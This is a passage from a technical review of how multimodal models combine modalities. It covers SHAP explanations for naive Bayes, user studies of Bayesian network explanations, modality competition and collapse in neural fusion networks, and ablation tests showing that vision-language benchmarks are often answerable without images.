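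The source of the difficulty is easy to see in the call-centre model. If we know some of the signs, the expected value of the class is the probability of anger:

P(anger | known signs) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(prior log-odds + sum of the known weights of evidence)))

The probability can't be split into separate terms like the sum inside the brackets, because how much a frown raises the probability depends on which other signs we already know. There are 2ⁿ combinations of *n* signs. The proof uses number partitioning, the problem of deciding whether a list of numbers can be divided into two groups with the same total.

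The theorem concerns exact scores in the worst case, so it doesn't rule out good approximations. A naive Bayes model can still compute the prediction itself quickly. Most importantly for multimodal models, the computation needed for the scores grows with the number of features. Treating voice and face as two whole inputs gives only four combinations to check, and three modalities give eight. But 50 separate features give about 10¹⁵ combinations, and a long recording can have thousands of time steps.

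Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé (2023), in *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier*, seem to contradict this. They give a formula whose cost grows only in proportion to the number of variables. Leaving out the optional weights that their classifier gives to variables, it is

credit of an observation = its weight of evidence − average weight of evidence from that variable

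In the original call-centre model, a raised voice has a weight of 1.792 and a voice that is not raised −0.811. One customer in five raises their voice, so the average weight is −0.290. The credit for a raised voice is its weight minus this average, which is 2.082.

The two results are compatible because Lemaire and colleagues explain the log-odds, which are a sum, rather than the class or its probability. They also treat unknown features differently. Their definition uses the average output given the known features, but their derivation uses each unknown feature's overall average, as if it were independent of the known features. A raised voice makes anger more likely and therefore also makes a frown more likely, but the derivation leaves out this link. Without it, each observation adds the same amount in every order, so there is no need to average over orders.

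Both simplifications are necessary. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that exact SHAP scores for a naive Bayes classifier's probabilities are intractable even if all features are independent. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) examine linear regression, whose output is a sum, on features generated by a hidden Markov model. Exact scores are easy to compute if the unknown features are drawn independently of the known ones, but intractable if they are drawn conditionally on the known ones.

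Data over time can be an exception. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions*, proved that exact scores of the demanding kind take only polynomial time for decision trees and some sequence models if the features form a chain, with each depending directly only on the one before it. The problem is intractable again if the chain is hidden, as in a speech recogniser, rather than made up of the observed features.

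### Do people understand the explanations?

A person can see every number in a model and still not follow how it reached a conclusion. Yuan, Lim and Lu (2011), in *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks*, distinguish explaining a model (presenting the knowledge stored in it) from explaining its reasoning. They note that the reasoning of Bayesian networks is harder to explain than that of programs that try to imitate human reasoning, because the networks follow the rules of probability.

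Kyrimi and colleagues tried to explain this reasoning to doctors. Their network predicts whether an injured patient will develop coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot, from what doctors can observe in the first ten minutes of hospital care. The explanation has three levels. The first lists the main evidence for and against the prediction, the second shows how this evidence changed intermediate variables such as the severity of tissue injury, and the third shows what each observation contributed to that change.

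Sixteen clinicians each assessed ten cases, half with only the prediction and half with the prediction and an explanation. In 71 percent of their initial assessments, the explanation contained at least half of the factors the clinician considered important. They rated 65.2 percent of the explanations as clear, though some found the third level too wordy. But the explanations did not measurably increase their trust in the model (p = 0.82), and the clinicians planned the same actions as before. The study used only cases the model had got right, so it could not show whether explanations help clinicians notice a wrong prediction.

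Sevilla and colleagues used "factor arguments" to show how evidence leads to a conclusion. These are chains of statements, for example that an abnormal X-ray suggests either tuberculosis or cancer, and that the absence of tuberculosis therefore points to cancer. The software presents two chains separately only if their joint effect is close to the product of their separate effects. Twenty-five people with backgrounds in computing and engineering compared the method with two others, and the researchers discarded four people's answers. Participants rated how well each explanation helped them understand the change in probabilities on a five-point scale. Factor arguments scored 4.1, compared with 3.15 for Kyrimi's method and 3.24 for a plain statement of the change with pictures of the network before and after.

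These scores measure only whether people felt they understood. The chains also only approximate the network. When Sevilla and colleagues used them to reconstruct the network's probabilities, the average error was between 7 and 14 percentage points. So even a graphical model can need a post hoc explanation, which may not be faithful. The method is practical only for networks of up to about 20 variables.

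*Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, by Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, reports a later test in which only 65 percent of participants could identify an example of a node after an introduction to Bayesian networks. The introduction did not cover explaining away because it might be too difficult. Most participants said that factor arguments helped them understand a prediction and increased their trust in it. This is weak evidence because there was no control group and the analysis excluded people who scored below four out of five on the introductory quiz.

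*Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* (Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative test, which had questions with right and wrong answers. It randomly assigned 124 people to see small networks with written explanations, coloured and animated explanations, both, or neither. One network concerned an invented skin condition. Learning that a patient had used a certain sunscreen raised the probability of the condition by 28 percentage points. The sunscreen itself protected slightly against the condition, lowering the probability by 4 points, but people who used it had probably visited a beach that caused the condition, which added 32 points. A reader cannot tell from the arrows alone which effect is larger.

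Explanations raised the average mark by 0.21 to 0.51 on questions worth one mark each, including questions about causes with a shared effect. They made no detectable difference on questions that required participants to take what they had read about a path and apply it to a new observation. Participants could find answers in the explanations, but there is no sign that they learned to reason with the network. None of these four studies compared a graphical model with a neural network, so they do not show which kind of model people understand better.

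### What makes a graphical model readable

Despite these disappointing results, a model that is hard to follow can still be easy to examine. Sevilla (2021), in *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks*, calls large networks "daunting" but points out that their variables and parameters have clear meanings. Anyone with labelled calls can test whether the model is right to omit an arrow between voice and face by checking whether angry customers who raise their voices frown more often than other angry customers. If the microphone fails, the model can still compute an exact prediction from the face alone, without retraining.

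The user studies hardly tested this advantage. Some of Babakov and colleagues' participants asked for a way to change the evidence and see how the prediction changes, which ordinary Bayesian network software already offers. Nyberg and colleagues removed this function and the probability tables from all versions of their display.

But not every graphical model can be questioned in this way. The table compares the models discussed so far.

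| Model | Do the variables have known meanings? | Does the evidence add up in any order? | Can we leave out a modality exactly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small Bayesian network with shared effects | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multi-stream hidden Markov model for speech | Roughly | Only when comparing given state sequences | Yes |
| Probabilistic circuit | Inputs and class only | Not in general | Yes |
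| Deep Boltzmann machine | Inputs only | No | No |

The only property all graphical models share is a graph or formula that shows how the probability is put together. Only some of them let a reader see what each modality contributed, and even those can be hard to follow when they have many variables.

Graphical models share the most useful of these properties, additive evidence, with other models. Van den Broeck and colleagues note that a naive Bayes classifier computes its probabilities in the same form as logistic regression, as does a single neuron with a sigmoid output. Given the same weights, a reader can split the log-odds of all three into the same terms. But only naive Bayes also defines a prediction when an input is missing.

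## Why does a neural fusion network hide which modality it used?

A neural fusion network passes a weighted sum of inputs from different modalities through a nonlinear function and builds further layers on the result, so its output is generally no longer a sum of separate contributions from each modality. This mixing makes it hard to see which modality the network used. It is also hard because voice and face usually agree in natural data, and because training can settle on one modality when several would work.

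### Mixing in hidden layers

Take a network with one hidden layer, a voice input v and a face input f. Each hidden unit j computes

hⱼ = g(aⱼv + bⱼf + cⱼ)

and the network adds up the units to get its score:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + d

Here g is a fixed function, and training sets the weights a, b, c, w and d. If g returns its input unchanged, the network is linear and we can rearrange the score:

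score = (sum of wⱼaⱼ) × v + (sum of wⱼbⱼ) × f + constant

The voice and face terms separate like this no matter how many linear layers the network has. But most networks use a nonlinear g, such as ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The unit ReLU(v + f − 1) is 1 when voice and face are both 1, and 0 for the other three combinations of 0 and 1. No sum of a voice term and a face term can do this.

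Two such units are enough to build two of the toy classifiers. Let h₁ = ReLU(v + f) and h₂ = ReLU(v + f − 1). Then 4h₂ is BOTH, and 4h₁ − 4h₂ is EITHER. The two networks can share a hidden layer in which every unit gives voice and face a weight of 1, so we can't tell from those weights which classifier we have. We have to follow the calculation to the output. That is easy with two units but impractical with millions, most of which take mixtures as their inputs.

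Nonlinear hidden units don't mix the modalities if each unit receives only one. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, analyse a late-fusion network that passes each modality through its own nonlinear units and then adds up the results, so its score is a sum of one term per modality. Rajoli, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Aware SAM*, write that when a network merges the modalities from the start, their contributions become "intertwined", which makes them harder to distinguish but not necessarily less important.

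*A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower bound on the share of neurons that encode features from different modalities. If all modalities have the same number of features, the bound is one half for two modalities, two thirds for three and three quarters for four.

### How image information gets into text positions

Most current models that answer questions about pictures are transformers. A transformer divides the picture into patches and the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and stores a vector of numbers for each. Every layer updates the vector at each position:

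new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention output is a weighted sum of information from other positions, and the feed-forward step applies a small nonlinear network to the result. In many models the picture comes before the question and each position can only attend to earlier ones, so information can flow from the picture to the question but not back.

Suppose a model is asked whether a door is wood or metal. At the input, the vector for "door" depends only on the word, but after one layer it also contains information from the picture. We could still separate the text and image contributions inside the attention sum, but the feed-forward step processes them together, and later layers copy the mixture to other positions.

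Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured this flow by preventing chosen positions from attending to others in nine neighbouring layers at a time and recording how far the probability of the model's answer fell. Their main results are for LLaVA-1.5-13b, which has 40 layers, on questions of six types that it answered correctly.

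The image had a large effect on the answer, most of which passed through the text positions. Stopping the question positions from reading the image lowered the answer's probability by about 60 percent on average in the first few layers, and by another 21 percent or so around layer 10 for four of the six question types. The early drop came mainly from patches that did not show the objects the question was about, and the later one from patches that did. Stopping the last position, where the answer appears, from reading the image barely changed the probability for most question types. Stopping it from reading the question lowered the probability by up to about 30 percent on one type. These last two tests alone would make the answer seem to come from the text.

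The route that visual information takes through a model depends on the task. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that models recognised objects by reading the image directly, but answered questions about spatial relations through text positions that had already taken up visual information. The route also depends on the model's design. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) compared three ways of adding images to a language model. Image and text vectors gradually merged into a shared space when image tokens passed through all the layers, but the image vectors stayed separate in the two methods that inject visual information layer by layer.

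A model's image positions need not correspond to parts of the picture. *The Narrow Gate* (2024) found that in Chameleon-34B, attention from text to image was concentrated on three positions, one of which only marks the end of the image. Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. *When One Modality Sabotages the Others* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calls such reasoning traces opaque.

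### When voice and face always agree

If we can't follow the hidden layers, the inputs and outputs may not show which modality the network used either. Suppose that an angry voice always comes with an angry face, and a calm voice with a calm face. Then only the inputs (0,0) and (1,1) ever occur. EITHER, BOTH and VOICE-ONLY all return 0 for (0,0) and 4 for (1,1), so we could not tell them apart even after a million calls. Any linear model whose voice and face weights add up to 4 would also give these outputs, whether the weights are 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 0 and 4.

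Only mismatched inputs can separate the three classifiers, and we need both kinds. For an angry voice with a calm face, BOTH outputs 0, while EITHER and VOICE-ONLY output 4. For a calm voice with an angry face, EITHER outputs 4 and VOICE-ONLY outputs 0. We could create such inputs by combining one customer's voice with another's face, but the training data contained nothing like them, so it did not determine how the network should respond.

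In most real datasets, the modalities agree often but not always. If voice and face match in 98 percent of calls, the three classifiers can differ only on the other 2 percent, so their accuracies can differ by at most 2 percentage points. The mismatched calls may also be unusual in other ways. For example, the customer may be sarcastic or the camera faulty.

In visual question answering, the wording of a question often suggests the same answer as the picture. *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of vision-language models, gives the example "What color is the banana?" A model that uses the picture and a model that has only learned that bananas are yellow will give the same answer unless the picture shows a banana of another color, such as green.

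Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, deliberately created this kind of agreement in the training data and removed it from the evaluation data. Each example consisted of two images of a handwritten digit, one grey and one coloured, and the colour was strongly correlated with the digit only in the training data. A network trained on the grey images alone reached 99 percent accuracy, while a network trained on both reached only 45 percent. Training continued until the second network classified every training example correctly, so its training accuracy did not reveal the problem.

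Part of this loss occurred because the network averages the predictions of a grey branch and a coloured branch, so a bad coloured branch lowers the accuracy even if the grey one is good. But a different training method, which pushes the network to learn from the input it has underused, raised the same design's accuracy to 91 percent, so most of the loss came from training.

### Why training can favour one modality

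Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. An encoder is the part of the network that processes one modality before fusion. The step for each encoder is a product:

change in encoder ∝ error signal from the fused prediction × effect of the encoder on the fused prediction

All encoders share the same error signal. Once one encoder has reduced the error almost to zero, the others receive hardly any signal, even if they have learned very little. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes this as a structural consequence of training all modalities towards a shared objective.

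A small linear example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose angry customers have a voice feature of 2, a face feature of 1 and a correct score of 4, and all three values are 0 for calm customers. A late-fusion network multiplies each feature by two weights in succession and adds the results. If every weight starts at 0.1, each modality's combined weight, the product of its two weights, starts at 0.01. Each weight grows in proportion to the other weight in its pair, so both combined weights grow exponentially, but the exponent is twice as large for the voice. When the score for angry customers reaches 4, the combined weight has grown 193-fold for the voice and only 14-fold for the face. The voice then contributes 3.86 to the score and the face 0.14, although either feature alone could have produced the full score.

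Where the network fuses the modalities also affects how much it relies on each. If it adds the two weighted features first and then multiplies the sum by one shared weight, the same data and starting weights give 3.15 for the voice and 0.85 for the face. *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (2023) develops a general theory for linear networks of this kind. We can read the contributions from the weights after training because these networks are linear. Competition makes it hard to predict which modality a network will rely on, and this remains hard to determine after training when the network mixes the modalities.

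Which modality a network learns well can also depend on chance. Huang and colleagues proved, for a simplified kind of data, that their late-fusion network learns only some of the modalities well, namely those that happen to correlate more with the random starting weights of their encoders. This competition occurs even though the network doesn't mix its modalities at all.

### Experiments on modality competition

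Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, found that a network with more inputs often does worse than one with fewer, even though it could match the smaller network by setting the weights on the extra inputs to zero. They trained networks to recognise 400 types of human action in videos, using the frames, the sound and the optical flow, which describes motion between frames. The table shows accuracy in percent.

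| Inputs | Joint network | Best single-input network |
|---|---|---|
| Frames and sound | 71.4 | 72.6 (frames) |
| Frames and flow | 71.3 | 72.6 (frames) |
| Sound and flow | 58.3 | 62.1 (flow) |
| All three | 70.0 | 72.6 (frames) |

The joint networks usually did better on the training videos but worse on new ones. Wang and colleagues concluded that the networks overfitted, and that different modalities overfit at different rates. When they weighted the training signals to correct for this, accuracy with frames and sound rose to 75.8 percent. So the sound carried useful information that the networks had not learned to use under ordinary training.

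Wu and colleagues measured a network's reliance on each modality by replacing the information one modality's branch receives from the other with an average, then calculating what share of its original accuracy the branch lost. In a network that recognised hand gestures from colour and depth video, the colour branch lost 63 percent of its accuracy when the depth information was replaced, but the depth branch lost only 1 percent when the colour information was replaced, so the network hardly used the colour video. Joint training can still outperform a single modality despite such imbalance. On this task, the jointly trained networks averaged 79.8 percent accuracy, compared with 77.6 percent for the best single modality.

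As a control, Wu and colleagues trained networks on two copies of the same input. The imbalance favoured each copy about equally often and averaged about zero, whereas with two different modalities it tended to favour one of them. This difference supports their "greedy learner" hypothesis that networks rely mainly on the modality they learn from fastest. The control also shows that the imbalance in a single network can be due to chance.

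*On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (2023) tested how much each encoder learned during joint training by training a simple classifier on its output. In networks that recognised actions from frames and optical flow, the flow encoder reached 48 percent accuracy when the network combined the modalities with a linear layer, but only 8 percent when it used attention. The frame encoder reached about 75 percent in both cases. The data were the same, so the difference in the flow encoder's accuracy came from the fusion method.

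Joint training does not always favor the strongest or fastest-learning modality. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) tested an artificial image task with three modalities, one of which had far more data than the others. A network trained on that modality alone reached 74.4 percent accuracy, but the encoder for that modality in a joint late-fusion network reached only 2.6 percent. This probably happened because the joint network reduced its training error to zero before any encoder had learned useful features.

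However, a low score for a single encoder can be misleading. In *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* (2026), fusion by attention in both directions lowered the accuracy of the dominant modality's pathway by an average of 11.6 percentage points across seven settings. But the test used a classifier trained on both modalities, so part of the drop may come from giving it input from only one.

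Recent systems still have this problem. *SiMO* (2026) reports that an object detector trained jointly on camera and LiDAR (laser distance sensor) data did worse than LiDAR alone. It attributes this to the network learning 3D positions faster from LiDAR, which measures them directly, than from flat images. In forecasting from numbers and written reports, *Does Text Actually Help?* (2026) found that existing fusion designs let a network use the text's content but do not force it to. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) reports better results for joint training, with models in three families doing best when they had all their modalities. But when one was missing, they generally did worse than models trained on a single modality, which suggests that they had learned to depend on combinations.

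Competition can also prevent a network from learning such combinations. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *MSCR* that a model that relies too heavily on one modality tends to overlook synergistic information. In the call centre, a network that quickly learns that raised voices usually mean anger has little error left to learn from, so it may not learn that a smile can change what a raised voice means.

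### Modality collapse

Modality collapse occurs when a model relies on some of its modalities and ignores the rest. Differences in learning speed may not be the only cause. Chaudhuri and colleagues trace collapse to the mixing of features from different modalities in the same neurons. Suppose one neuron carries a useful voice feature together with noise from the face. Training strengthens the neuron because the voice feature is useful, but the neuron then also passes on more of the noise, which can mask useful information from the face. The face then seems to contribute nothing, even though its encoder receives informative data.

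They tested this explanation on hospital records. When the network ended up ignoring a modality, that modality's encoder learned less than the same encoder did when given its own training objective, and the gap grew as they added modalities. They also developed a method to separate noisy features from useful ones. With some modalities missing, it raised the score for predicting death from 0.824 to 0.853, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These results fit the explanation but do not rule out others, and some of the proofs assume that every feature carries the same amount of unique information about the target.

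### Is this just a fact about correlated data?

When modalities agree, the difficulty comes from correlated data rather than from neural networks. If voice and face always match, the outputs of a naive Bayes model reveal no more about which one it used than those of a transformer. Sim and colleagues also list biased datasets and tasks that need only one modality among the causes of collapse. But with naive Bayes, we can look up the probabilities for each modality instead of relying on the outputs.

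Competition affects only some graphical models. A naive Bayes model usually learns by counting how often angry and calm customers raise their voices and, separately, how often they frown. The counts for the face are the same whether or not the model includes the voice, so neither modality can reduce the weight of the other. But two signs that always occur together each keep their full weight, which causes the double counting described earlier.

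A conditional random field learns to predict the label directly, so it has no such protection. If two signs always match, the data determine only the sum of their weights, and the split between them depends on the training method. Models with hidden variables can also have several solutions that fit equally well. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that some of the earliest reports of modality collapse concerned multimodal generative models. These include variational autoencoders, graphical models that use neural networks to compute their probabilities.

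A model mixes modalities if they share nonlinear hidden layers. Neural fusion networks have such layers, except for late-fusion networks that only add up separate scores. A deep Boltzmann machine also mixes modalities, in its shared top layer. The shallow graphical models that the 2017 survey called interpretable have no such layers. Naive Bayes and multi-stream hidden Markov models keep a separate factor for each modality. In a small Bayesian network, explaining away can make the effect of one modality depend on another, but only through named variables.

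## What does removing a modality show?

Since we usually can't follow the calculation inside a neural fusion network, we can instead remove one modality and see what happens to the output. Researchers call this ablation. It works with any model and needs no access to the hidden layers. But the model still needs some input in place of the removed modality, and the result depends on which replacement we choose. It also depends on whether we remove the modality from the full input or add it to an empty one.

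### Necessary or sufficient?

All three toy classifiers return 4 on the input (1,1). We remove a modality by setting it to 0, the value for calm. The table shows how many points the output drops when each modality is removed from (1,1), and how many points it rises when only that modality is added to (0,0).

| Classifier | Lost without voice | Lost without face | Earned by voice alone | Earned by face alone |
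|---|---|---|---|---|
| EITHER | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| BOTH | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| VOICE-ONLY | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The points lost when a modality is removed show whether it is necessary for the score of 4, and the points earned when it is used alone show whether it is sufficient. For EITHER, each modality is sufficient and neither is necessary. For BOTH, each is necessary and neither is sufficient. Someone who only removed modalities one at a time would conclude that EITHER relies on nothing, although it loses all 4 points when both are removed. The two tests give the same answer only for VOICE-ONLY.

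These numbers also depend on using calm as the reference input. A calm face is evidence against anger, so using one is not the same as leaving the face out. The call centre's naive Bayes model can represent either case, but most neural networks have no exact way to leave an input out, so the tester has to choose a replacement.

### Deletion, shuffling and contradiction

In a deletion test, the tester blanks the picture, replaces it with an average, or leaves it out of the prompt. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, object that blank inputs are unlike anything in the model's training data, so its response is unpredictable. For instance, a model might refuse to answer when the picture is blank, and its accuracy would then fall to zero even if it normally gets the answer from the text.

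A shuffling test avoids this by giving the model the picture from another example. Model reliance, a measure from Fisher and colleagues, uses the same kind of shuffling. The new picture may still not fit the question, such as a picture of a kitchen with a question about a bus.

A contradiction test uses a replacement that points to a different answer. The ostriches edited to have a third leg were one example. Another test changes a phrase in a caption, such as a number or an action, so that the caption no longer fits the picture, and checks whether the model detects the mismatch. Parcalabescu and Frank report that models in earlier studies were surprisingly bad at this. Contradiction is the most direct way to find out whether an answer depends on the picture, but someone has to make the altered picture or caption and work out the new right answer.

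### The perceptual score

Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, turned shuffling into a standard measure:

perceptual score = (accuracy with all modalities − accuracy with one modality shuffled) ÷ Z

Z makes scores comparable. It is either the model's own accuracy or the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Unlike model reliance, which uses a ratio of errors, the score starts from a difference in accuracy.

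We can compute the score for the toy classifiers, with Z as the model's accuracy. Suppose that half of all calls are angry and that voice and face always match, so every classifier is always right. If we shuffle the faces, each call has an even chance of getting an angry one. EITHER then misclassifies half of the calm calls and BOTH misclassifies half of the angry ones, so both are 75 percent accurate. Shuffling the voices has the same effect. Both classifiers therefore score 0.25 for each modality, although they combine the modalities in opposite ways. The score does distinguish VOICE-ONLY, which gets 0.5 for the voice and 0 for the face. To tell EITHER from BOTH, we would have to look at which calls each one misclassified.

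According to *SHAPE* (2022), swaps within a class and swaps between classes can push the score in opposite directions and cancel out in the average.

The score still fits the rough expectation that a model relies more on sound when the pictures are poor. In a model that counts the people in a scene from a picture and a sound recording, shuffling the sound lowered performance by 3.8 points when the pictures were sharp and by 9.9 points when they were poor.

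Removing a modality can also expose shortcuts. Gat and colleagues examined CSS, the most accurate of three models on a benchmark designed to penalise guessing from the question. Shuffling the pictures lowered its accuracy on yes-or-no questions only from 83.1 to 82.5 percent. CSS creates extra training examples by masking objects or words and changing the answer, which also changed the balance of "yes" and "no" in its training data. When Gat and colleagues trained an older model on samples from CSS, without altering any picture or question, its overall accuracy rose from 52.2 to 57.5 percent. CSS itself reached 57.9 percent, so most of the apparent progress had come from the balance of answers.

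### Does text or vision dominate?

Gat and colleagues found that models which answer questions about pictures usually relied more on the question than on the picture. The table shows their accuracy results, in percent, for LXMERT, a transformer from 2019, on the VQAv2 benchmark.

| Type of question | Intact | Pictures shuffled | Questions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69.0 | 36.5 | 27.4 |
| Yes or no | 85.3 | 64.6 | 63.8 |
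| Number | 52.7 | 14.6 | 13.0 |
| Other | 60.9 | 16.8 | 3.5 |

They also report that newer, more accurate models tend to rely less on the picture than older ones. Their VQAv2 results don't fit this trend, since LXMERT was the most accurate of the four models there and also lost the most points when the pictures were shuffled.

In the same year, Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021), in *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, seemed to find the opposite, that vision dominates. They gave five models, again including LXMERT, captioned photographs with either a phrase in the caption or an object in the picture missing, and tested whether the other modality helped the models fill the gap. Removing the picture made predictions of the missing words up to 25 percent worse. Removing the caption made predictions of the missing object only 1 to 10 percent worse, with LXMERT the least affected.

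The two results are compatible because the tests use different tasks. In question answering, the question defines the task, so without it even a person who had studied the picture would not know what to answer. The table supports this explanation. For yes-or-no and number questions, shuffling the pictures hurts performance almost as much as shuffling the questions. Shuffling the questions is clearly worse only for the other questions, where a swapped question probably requires a different kind of answer, such as a colour instead of an animal.

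In the gap-filling test, by contrast, the model always keeps the surroundings of the gap. The rest of a picture may reveal a lot about a hidden object, leaving less for the caption to add. Frank and colleagues suspect that the training labels also played a part. An automatic detector supplied the object categories, and its first choice matched the human label only 38 percent of the time in the subset they could check. A caption does little to help predict a wrong label, so the models may have learned to ignore captions for this task. The asymmetry remained when they changed the training objective, the starting weights and the way they masked overlapping regions. They did not retrain a model on clean labels, so their suspicion is untested.

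The two studies also used different versions of LXMERT. Gat and colleagues tested the official version on question answering, while Frank and colleagues used a version they had trained on image captions with the same procedure as the other four models. The first study measured the damage in percentage points of accuracy, and the second measured it as the relative increase in a prediction error. Even for a single design, which modality dominates depends on what the model has to predict, how it was trained and how we measure the damage.

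### When accuracy hides reliance

Parcalabescu and Frank argue instead that both studies went wrong by measuring performance, because a model can rely on a modality without getting more answers right, for instance when it misreads a picture. The problem is worst for models that are often wrong. A model with 10 percent accuracy can lose at most 10 points when the picture is removed, however much it relies on the picture. Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in probability that don't cross the decision threshold. For example, a yes-or-no prediction stays the same if removing the picture lowers the probability of the right answer from 95 to 55 percent.

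Shuffling causes a further problem when the task is to judge whether a picture and a caption match. Take a perfect model and a test in which half of the pairs match. After we shuffle the pictures, almost no pairs match, so the model correctly answers "no match" every time. But we score it against the original labels, so its accuracy falls to 50 percent. Shuffling the captions has the same effect, so the test would give picture and caption equal scores for every perfect model. Parcalabescu and Frank propose a method called MM-SHAP, which divides the model's output, instead of its accuracy, between picture and caption.

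### Answering without the picture

Accuracy tests are still the most common way to examine current models. In the experiment by Asadi and colleagues, four models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and two versions of Gemini, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro) kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy without images. The six benchmarks were VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (general medicine), MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) and two sets of questions about videos. The prompts were the same with and without images, and did not mention that anything was missing. Averaged over the models, the share of accuracy kept ranged from 60 to 99 percent across the benchmarks and was highest on the three medical ones.

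The share of accuracy a model keeps without images needs to be corrected for random guessing. VQA-RAD consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that scores 70 percent with images could keep 71 percent of that accuracy by guessing without them. On MedXpertQA-MM, which has five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5 percent with images and answered 877 of 2,000 questions, or 43.9 percent, correctly without them. It kept 67 percent of its accuracy but only 52 percent of its lead over random guessing, which is still a lot for questions meant to test the reading of medical images.

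The models also differ in ways the average doesn't show. According to counts from a later step of Asadi and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Pro answered 32 percent of the MicroVQA questions correctly without images and 69 percent with them. The images added 37 percentage points, which is more than half of the model's accuracy with images. This doesn't match the paper's statement that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them.

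The text of a question can reveal a lot about its answer. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA, without the images. It outscored radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. The model was released about nine months before the benchmark, so its original training is unlikely to have included the answers. It must have learned regularities in how the questions and answer options were written. This result is evidence about the benchmark, not about the frontier models, which had no such training.

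When images were removed, GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks tested if the prompt mentioned the removal and asked for a best guess. It did better without this notice in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subject categories, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that answers as if there were an image uses hidden patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. They acknowledge that they have not observed such a mechanism. The notice might simply make the model more cautious.

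Whatever its cause, this result suggests that benchmark designers miss some questions that don't need the image when they use the common method of asking a model to guess without it. It also shows that two ways of deleting the same image can give different measurements. When models weren't told that the image was missing, they often described it in detail, so a fluent description is not evidence that a model used an image.

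### Which questions need the picture?

Madaan and colleagues tested three models of different sizes on 23 multiple-choice benchmarks, combining their answers by vote. They compared accuracy before and after shuffling the picture, the question or both. The models needed the picture and question together on only four benchmarks.

Models given only the text often beat chance by a wide margin, with a lead of 35 points on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 26 points on GQA, which tests reasoning about everyday scenes. On many benchmarks designed to stop models from guessing from the text, models could guess from the picture instead. On MMBench, models given the right picture but the wrong question beat chance by 41 points. They could still see the answer options, so they could pick the one that best fitted the picture.

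Larger models were no less prone to answering from one modality. On several benchmarks, they were more accurate than smaller models with only one modality intact as well as with both. A benchmark's overall score can also hide questions that need only one modality. Questions based on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, made up one of the four benchmarks that seemed to need both inputs, yet models did well on the questions about the relative location of objects using the text alone. POPE, another of the four, avoids this problem by asking several yes-or-no questions about each picture, some with the answer "yes" and some with "no", so a model that ignores either the picture or the question scores close to chance. Madaan and colleagues recommend always reporting the scores for each modality alone alongside benchmark results.

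*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reached similar conclusions with newer models. It gave five models the text of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks, eight times each, without the images. The models were right 66.7 percent of the time on AI2D and 51.2 percent on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro. The audit removed 41 percent of all questions because the models could answer them too reliably from the text, then removed others that were too easy or had faulty answers. The average score of 27 models dropped by 20.3 percent on the remaining questions, so the questions that didn't need the image had inflated scores, but the models' ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.98).

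MMMU-Pro excludes questions that several text-only models could solve, yet GPT-5.1 answered 829 of its 1,730 questions correctly without images. Asadi and colleagues filtered more strictly, removing every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left about a quarter of each of three benchmarks and lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy with images on MicroVQA from 61.5 to 15.4 percent.

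Part of that fall comes from the filter. With five options, three models guessing independently at random would eliminate 49 percent of the questions. The filter also keeps questions where the text suggests a wrong answer, which helps explain why a model given the images scores below the 20 percent expected from chance. Asadi and colleagues say the scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering.

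Selecting difficult questions doesn't show that they need the picture, because a difficult question may still be answerable from its text. *KMMMU* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2026), for example, selected for difficulty by starting with about 68,000 Korean exam questions and keeping only those that four multimodal models got wrong.

Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, tried to control how much a question's wording reveals. They collected 540 pictures from 21 existing benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each, the last from the picture alone. They then removed the pictures and tested six open models. On the original questions, the models' accuracy fell by 34 to 61 points, to only 5 to 9 percent. On the new questions, it fell less, by 16 to 45 points on average.

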